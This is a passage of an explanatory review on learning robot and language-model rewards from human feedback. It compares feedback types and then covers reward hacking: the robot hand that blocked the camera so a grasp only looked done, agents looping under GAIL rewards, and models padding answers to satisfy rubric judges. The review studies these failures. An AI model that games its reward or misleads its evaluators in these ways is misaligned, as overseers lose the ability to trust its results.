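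Without a simulator, someone may have to reset the scene after each attempt. If each reset takes a minute, the resets for 540 attempts use up all nine hours and leave no time for scores, comparisons or comments. The figure of 202 demonstrations already allows for reset time, and behavioural cloning can learn from those demonstrations without any practice.

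## Which source does best on the same tasks, and does combining them help?

Studies with real people usually compare only two kinds of feedback. White and colleagues had 20 people grade clips and compare them, and Yang and colleagues had 10 people give comments and comparisons. Larger tests replace the person with a program that computes its answers from the task's true reward. The program can answer thousands of questions on many tasks, but it makes only the mistakes that the researchers build in.

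### One formula for every kind of feedback

An algorithm that combines different kinds of feedback needs a common way to relate them to the reward. The usual framework is reward-rational choice, from Jeon and colleagues. It specifies the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The value V(c) in the Boltzmann formula is the average return of the behaviour ψ(c).

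Suppose the kitchen robot can do only four things: walk straight to the dishwasher, for a return of 6.56, take the detour (5.31), run (3.24) or stand still (0). With β = 1, the formula gives:

| Feedback | Options | Grounding | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The four trajectories | The trajectory itself | The person walks straight there | 76% |
| Score | "Good" or "bad" | "Good" stands for what the robot did, "bad" for what the person expected | The robot walks straight there, the person expected the detour and presses "good" | 78% |
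| Sentence | "Walk to the dishwasher", "Take the cup to the dishwasher" or "Don't run" | All trajectories that fit the sentence, each equally likely | The person says "Walk to the dishwasher" | 65% |

"Don't run" has a probability of only 9%, because standing still also fits the instruction, which lowers the average. A robot that took it literally might therefore stand still. Under reward-rational choice, the robot also considers what else the person could have said, and someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

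Scores fit this framework least well. The grounding of "bad" depends on what the person expected, which nobody records. If they had expected the robot to run, the probability of "good" in the example would be 97% instead of 78%. A scale from 1 to 10 is even harder to ground because no particular behaviour corresponds to a 7. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) grounds every rating in the rated clip. All ten options then have the same return, so the formula gives each a probability of 10% under any reward function, and the rating carries no information. In practice, the paper fits ratings by squared error instead.

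For demonstrations, the framework assumes that the person picks a whole trajectory in advance. That isn't possible if the cup might slip, because the person has to see what happens before choosing the next action. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the formula to one action at a time. For sentences, a designer has to list everything the person might have said and learn which trajectories fit each sentence. A description such as "broken cups are bad" has no obvious grounding, because it gives the sign of a weight rather than a set of trajectories.

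The framework's main benefit is a simple rule for combining sources. If the person's answers are independent once the reward is fixed, the probability of all the answers is the product of their separate probabilities. In the yard, the trips fit equally well whether the person dislikes mud (weight −1.39) or likes shade (weight 1.39). Suppose the person now compares two clips of sunny routes, one dry and one muddy. Someone who dislikes mud picks the dry route 80% of the time, while someone who only likes shade picks it 50% of the time. If the person picks the dry route in three such comparisons, the probability that they dislike mud rises from 50% to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.5³) = 80%.

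Pieces of feedback are probably not independent when people can choose what kind to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path shows that no correction seemed good enough. Jeon and colleagues model the choice of feedback type as another choice from a set of options. In a simulated test, combining this choice with the feedback itself ruled out more wrong rewards than using the feedback alone.

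### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks. Six tasks required a simulated body to run, hop, walk or swim, one used a robot arm, and three involved driving. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 labels per task, based on clips of up to 50 steps, and repeated this five times.

| Feedback | How the program produced it | How the reward model learned from it |
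|---|---|---|
| Score | Sorted the clips' returns into ten bands of equal width | Squared error |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher return, and skipped near-ties | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | Let a trained expert act from the clip's starting point | Bradley–Terry, against random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired the expert's version with the original clip | Bradley–Terry |
| Description | Grouped similar steps and averaged their true rewards | Squared error |
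| Comparison of descriptions | Preferred the group with the higher average | Bradley–Terry |

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task. On three tasks, some learned rewards produced agents as good as the expert. On others, including swimming, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

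The "descriptions" contain no sentences, so their success is not evidence that language works well as feedback. The program divided up to 500,000 steps into 10,000 groups of about 50 and gave the reward model the average true reward of each group. A score was one rounded number for a whole clip. To provide the same descriptions, a person would have to rate 10,000 combinations of joint positions and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

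The number of labels also matters. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, 10,000 comparisons would take about 19 hours, though Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 per robot task. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, performance fell relatively little with comparisons but became noticeably worse with scores and descriptions. That test may be unfair to scores and descriptions, because the program had set the bands and groups using the full dataset.

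Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward followed the true one. Most followed it closely, but rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections did not. How closely a reward followed the true one was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On the simulated humanoid task, agents came close to the expert even though the learned rewards correlated less with the true reward than on the other body tasks, particularly when they came from demonstrations. With the four-legged robot, a learned reward could follow the true one closely and still produce a mediocre agent. Part of the explanation may be that shaping can change a reward a great deal without changing the best policy. A small error can also greatly harm performance if it occurs where the agent makes an important choice.

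The simulated people made no mistakes in the main comparison. In a separate test, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the feedback. Scores and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions did, but the agents were often surprisingly unaffected. Moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections.

Metz and colleagues put the six reward models on the same scale and averaged their predictions. With the two-legged running robot, the result matched the best single source. With the walking robot, it was no better than the average single source, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain didn't reliably fix this. In earlier trials with the running robot, most combinations of two or three sources did better without corrections, the weakest source, so adding a poor source to an average can make it worse.

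### One reward for four sources

Baur and colleagues use MAVRL to fit a single reward model to all the feedback instead of averaging, with a separate formula for each kind. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry formula, demonstrations use the Boltzmann formula for each action, and scores use ordered categories with cutpoints. The fourth kind is an emergency stop, whose probability rises with how much value the agent's recent actions have lost.

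Baur and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. Three were grid worlds, one with a cliff, one with a trap and one with a sparse reward. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, in CartPole it balances a pole on a cart, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. Simulated people gave the following amounts of feedback:

| Tasks | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Scores | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
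| Each grid world | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

In the results below, 0 is the return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 is the return of a nearly optimal agent trained on the true reward. Each number is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Scores | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
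| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Demonstrations were the best single source in the sparse grid and LunarLander, where rewards are sparse. A successful demonstration shows where the goal is, while clips of random movement in the sparse grid probably seldom reach it. But in the grid with a trap, one demonstration was much less useful than 64 comparisons, perhaps because an expert who avoids the trap reveals little about it. In CartPole, scores were the best single source by a small margin.

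Fitting one reward to all the feedback worked much better than averaging separate reward models, which reached only 54.9 in the grid with a cliff. But demonstrations alone did clearly better than all four sources together in LunarLander, and slightly better in Acrobot. Baur and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in a summary for general readers, that combining feedback types "reliably beat using any single type alone".

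The combination also had far more data. In each grid world it used 385 labels, while the reward model for comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same total for every combination: 256 labels in LunarLander and 64 in each of the other tasks. A search chose how to divide the labels among the sources. In Acrobot and CartPole, nearly every combination scored close to 100. The other four tasks were more informative:

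| Task | Best single source | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (scores) | 99.1 (demonstrations and scores) | 61.9 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and scores) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and scores) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and scores) | 112.4 |

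With equal budgets, using all four sources never clearly beat the best single source. In two of the grids, demonstrations and scores together did much better than the same number of labels of either kind alone. But picking the best of six pairs after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage of pairs, and many of the grid averages have standard errors of around 10 points. The results are also too erratic to support a fine ranking. Demonstrations alone scored 45.4 in the grid with a cliff, compared with 80.4 from a single demonstration in the first test.

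The budget is also measured in labels rather than minutes, so a demonstration counts the same as a comparison, although it takes far longer on a real robot.

### How much to trust each source

In these tests, the simulated people made mistakes according to the same formulas that MAVRL used to interpret them, which real people wouldn't do. Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the algorithm is wrong about a source. They made the simulated person's comparisons and demonstrations nearly random while the algorithm still assumed a reliable person. For scores they added noise, and for stops they changed how readily the person intervened. With all four sources in use, the results in the grid worlds were:

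| Corrupted source | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Scores | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The other sources made up for bad comparisons, scores or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. In each of the first two grids, corrupting the only demonstration among the 385 labels did about as much damage as corrupting all the labels.

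This is partly because the algorithm assumed demonstrations were far more reliable (β = 10) than the corrupted ones were (β = 0.1). Suppose one action is worth 0.5 more than another. With β = 10, a person takes the worse action about once in 150 times, so the algorithm treats each action as very strong evidence. With β = 0.1, they take the worse action 49% of the time, so their choice is hardly evidence. The errors in 64 random comparisons also partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single demonstration.

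Baur and colleagues stress that their method needs no hand-set weights for the different sources, but the assumed values of β act much like weights. Rescaling the rewards can make up for a wrong β when there is only one source, but not when there are two, because the ratio between their β values affects how much each source counts.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β separately for each source by first asking the person to pursue a known goal and measuring how often their choices fall short of it. In simulated grid worlds, 20 answers about known goals were enough to estimate β, and rewards inferred with that estimate were about as good as those inferred with the true β. When the simulated person was very unreliable, they were also much better than rewards inferred with the common default of β = 1.

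Assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. If someone's choice is worth d less than the best option, its probability under their true reward is at most exp(−β·d). For d = 1, that limit is 37% with β = 1 and 0.005% with β = 10. An algorithm that overestimates how reliably the person chooses will therefore rule out the true reward because of one mistake. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β, so a low estimate does little harm.

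Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors. It improved the rewards inferred from simulated demonstrators who were too short-sighted or who considered only the most intense moments. It didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic, because no value of β produces behaviour like theirs.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method with seven real people. Each person was assigned five reward functions in a grid world and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. The controls were deliberately slippery, which made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from the other four reward functions improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made no difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm also chose which kind of feedback to use, since it could then rely on comparisons. This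 calibration was possible because the study assigned the rewards. When people act on their own preferences, the reward is unknown, so the designer has to estimate β and the reward together or estimate β in a separate exercise.

### Which source to ask for first

A common method is to learn a reward from demonstrations first and then refine it with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used it for Atari games in 2018, and Bıyık and colleagues used it for robots in a paper published in 2022. Jeon and colleagues found support for this method in simulated grid worlds. Their algorithm made ten queries, each for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would rule out more rewards. It started with demonstrations, which ruled out many wrong rewards at once but soon added little, and then switched to comparisons. Using both gave better rewards than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries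 than comparisons alone.

The simulated person in that test never made a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order can reverse if people are unreliable. When they simulated someone with the same low β for every kind of feedback, a comparison carried more information than a demonstration. A very unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from all possible trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward. With a comparison, the algorithm can choose two trajectories so that a preference for either one is informative. Starting with demonstrations therefore makes sense only if people can do the task reasonably well.

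Larian and colleagues found that the best source also depends on the amount of feedback. With five labels of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because each one implies that the expert's trajectory is better than every other trajectory from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two with different starting points or two bad ones, while demonstrations never show which of two bad trajectories is worse. The proof assumes a person who answers perfectly.

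The choice of questions and environments mattered more than the kind of feedback. When the algorithm used the true reward to pick layouts and questions, every kind of feedback led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in new layouts, but none did with the same number of randomly chosen questions. In a world with lava, random emergency stops did better than random comparisons because the stops came just before the robot would have entered the lava, while the two trajectories in a random pair rarely differed in whether they touched it.

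### Sentences that clarify demonstrations

None of these comparisons included real sentences. *Masked IRL* combines sentences with demonstrations so that each can clarify what is ambiguous in the other. Suppose someone says only "Stay away" and moves a robot arm along a curved path around a laptop. The sentence doesn't name the laptop, and the person could have curved the path for another reason, such as to keep the arm near them.

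A language model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It rewrites the instruction to explain how the two paths differ, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations are possible, it returns all of them, and each becomes a separate training example. A language model then marks which of the numbers describing the scene are relevant to the rewritten instruction. The tests used 19 numbers to describe the scene, covering the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and the person.

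The reward model trains by maximum-entropy IRL with an added penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the numbers and all the recorded states. The change is a random amount between 0 and 1. In the yard, suppose the instruction makes mud relevant and shade irrelevant. A reward with a weight of 1.39 on shade then gets an average penalty of 0.70 per state, while a reward with a weight of −1.39 on mud gets none, so training favours the mud explanation.

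With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the language model's judgment when it wrongly marks a number as irrelevant. Setting the marked numbers to zero would be simpler, but the reward model could then never correct such a mistake.

The simulated task was to hand over a coffee mug. A program generated 242 preferences by making each of five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, good, bad or irrelevant. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the method did up to 15% better than earlier IRL methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. However, the simulated results use invented preferences and matching instructions. A person's path may also curve for reasons unrelated to their goal, such as an awkward grip, and the language model could then clarify the instruction wrongly.

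## Do agents exploit learned rewards as they exploit hand-written ones?

Agents exploit learned rewards too, for much the same reason. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because its score was only loosely related to finishing the race. A reward model also only approximates the intended goal. It learns from a limited set of clips or answers, and it is most accurate on behaviour that resembles them. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the model rates highest, including behaviour it rates too highly. As the agent's behaviour changes, it also moves away from the data on which the model was accurate.

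### Picking the best of N

Suppose a robot tries N ways of loading a cup, and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predicted reward is the true quality plus an independent random error of the same size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that on average the real share of the winner's predicted reward is

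Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2

The other half is luck. Now suppose there is also a loophole, and one attempt in 1,000 leaves the cup where it only looks loaded. That attempt has a true quality of −2, but the model predicts a reward of 10.

| Attempts, N | Predicted reward, no loophole | True quality, no loophole | True quality, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
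| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

Random errors by themselves only slow the improvement. With the loophole, true quality peaks and then collapses, because at large N some attempt almost certainly hits the loophole. Yet the loophole would appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs of attempts, so a developer who tested the model on new comparisons would probably miss it.

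Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that simple noise can't explain a fall in true quality. They mainly attribute the fall to behaviour outside the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that people trained to grasp an object by comparing video clips of its behavior. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The reward model had correctly predicted that the evaluators would prefer these clips. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, and people giving scores would have been fooled too. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier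 to judge.

Exploitation can also happen without any human error. In one test by Christiano and colleagues, a program used the true game score to compare clips correctly, but it saw only clips from the beginning of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

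### Imitating without finishing

GAIL's usual reward for resembling the expert is never negative, so an agent loses future reward by finishing the task. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the consequence in a task with three states, which could be a cup on the table, in the robot's hand and in the dishwasher. The expert picks up the cup and delivers it. The robot picks it up, puts it back, picks it up again and then delivers it. A perfect classifier gives these rewards:

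| Action | Share of expert's actions | Share of robot's actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Put back | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Deliver | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's behaviour earns a return of 1.78 and the robot's detour earns 2.44. Knox and Stone found the same kind of loop in people's scores.

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block or push it next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely with this reward. They attribute the failure to the reward's bias against finishing, although they don't describe the arm looping. When the classifier also learned a reward for the state after the task has ended, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

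The same bias can make a useless reward look good. A simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's performance when its reward came from an untrained classifier that gave every action the same positive reward. The robot earned more the longer it stayed upright, and staying upright was most of the task.

A classifier may also recognise the expert by something irrelevant. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When they added two other blocks to the scene, the score of a GAIL agent fell from about 165 to about 30 out of 200. The classifier had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the robot's attempts however good they were. To fix this, they penalised the classifier if it could tell the demonstrations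 from the robot's attempts using only the first ten frames, which come before any meaningful action. With this change, the agent scored about 180 despite the extra blocks.

### Images that seem to match

Rewards based on matching images to text often give credit for behaviour that doesn't fit the instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found high rewards in three games even for pairs of behaviour and instruction that the researchers had altered. In a simulation, it also found that such false positives did more harm than giving no language-based reward.

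The problem persists in newer models. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model judging robot attempts answered "yes" too often when asked if the robot had succeeded. Counting only answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

By contrast, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found no reward hacking. The true reward kept rising along with the model's reward until training ended. This shows that an imperfect reward can be useful, but with longer training the true reward might still have fallen, as it does between 100 and 1,000 attempts in the table above.

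### Measuring overoptimisation

Human labels are too expensive for precise measurements of this effect, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers and treated its ratings as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each small model, either by picking the best of N answers or by reinforcement learning. With more optimisation, the large model's ratings first rose and then fell.

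They measured how far the language model had drifted from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) over the answers it now gives. Here π is an answer's probability now and π₀ its probability at the start. For best-of-N, this is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true rating followed

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N

R = d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

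α represents the initial benefit of optimising and β the growing damage. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-N peaks at a rating of 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

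Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true ratings, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true rating that optimisation could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, but either way the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. The pattern held when random noise made a third of the labels wrong, though real people's errors are less random than that.

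### Satisfying the rubric

With a rubric, an agent can exploit either the judge or the list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained language models on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked each criterion that an answer had newly met according to the training judge. This is how often all three disagreed with that judge:

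| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal, but it can't correct flaws in the rubrics. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

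*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the way rubrics add up points. In the dishwasher example, answer B earned 0.5 without telling the user to switch the machine off. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to medical questions and found that merely naming a relevant item raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

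During training, the model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group. They also voided a group's points under certain conditions, such as when an answer would delay urgent care. These changes raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. But rubric training doesn't always backfire. In creative writing, two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

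### Remedies

Collecting fresh feedback during training keeps the reward model accurate on the agent's current behavior. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong failure that feedback has to continue throughout training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final true rating by β·d·ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 2.5, four rounds would add 0.69. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. *MetaRubric* (2026) applies the idea of fresh feedback to rubrics by revising the criteria in response to the model's own answers.

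Averaging the scores of several reward models, together called an ensemble, cancels some of their errors. In the best-of-N example, averaging three models with independent errors raises the share of the predicted reward that is real from a half to three quarters. With 1,000 attempts and no loophole, true quality rises from 2.29 to 2.81. But averaging doesn't help if all three models have the same loophole. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of them, say in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

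*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of the criteria at every training step so that the model can't specialise in one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

Developers can also limit how far the agent drifts from its starting policy, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. The evidence for this method is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and gave no better true rating for the same amount of drift. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly found that a larger penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only once the model had stopped learning. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests allowing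 a divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

A developer can't rely on the training reward to decide when to stop early, because with the weak judge the reward kept rising after the true quality had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability the model gave to rubric-following answers with and without being shown the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the three frontier models' ratings, and a developer can measure it without an outside judge.

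Combining sources can expose errors that would stay hidden with only one. Hwang and colleagues found that adding written reasons to comparisons made reward models rely less on coincidental features such as colour. On new tasks, agents trained with these rewards did up to twice as well as those trained with the alternatives. Combining demonstrations with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did, could help in a similar way. But a second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Scores and comparisons from the same camera angle, for example, would both have rewarded the false grasp.

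### When people can't judge

These remedies bring the learned reward closer to people's judgements, which doesn't help if the judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this problem, because they defined the large reward model's scores as correct.

Scores, demonstrations and language are all limited by what people understand. People can't give useful scores to a proof they can't follow. An expert can't demonstrate a good solution without being able to recognise one. Methods that outperform their demonstrators rely on a ranking of the demonstrations or on an assumption that replaces the ranking. Someone writing a rubric can list only the faults they can think of.

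One reply is that judging is often easier than doing. Deep TAMER's trainers, for example, taught agents to bowl better than the trainers could. This works when people can easily see the result, such as how many pins fell, but they can miss mistakes in long medical answers.

Another response is to give evaluators better evidence. The white lines worked, but the researchers already knew what a real grasp looked like and had noticed the deception. For harder tasks, Gao and colleagues point to recursive reward modelling, a proposal to train AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. They mention it as a research direction with known theoretical limits, not as a tested solution.

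More evidence supports using strong models as judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, three frontier models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But the study tested them on questions that experts can judge, and the models may share blind spots with the judges used in training. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied in 2022 could not do.
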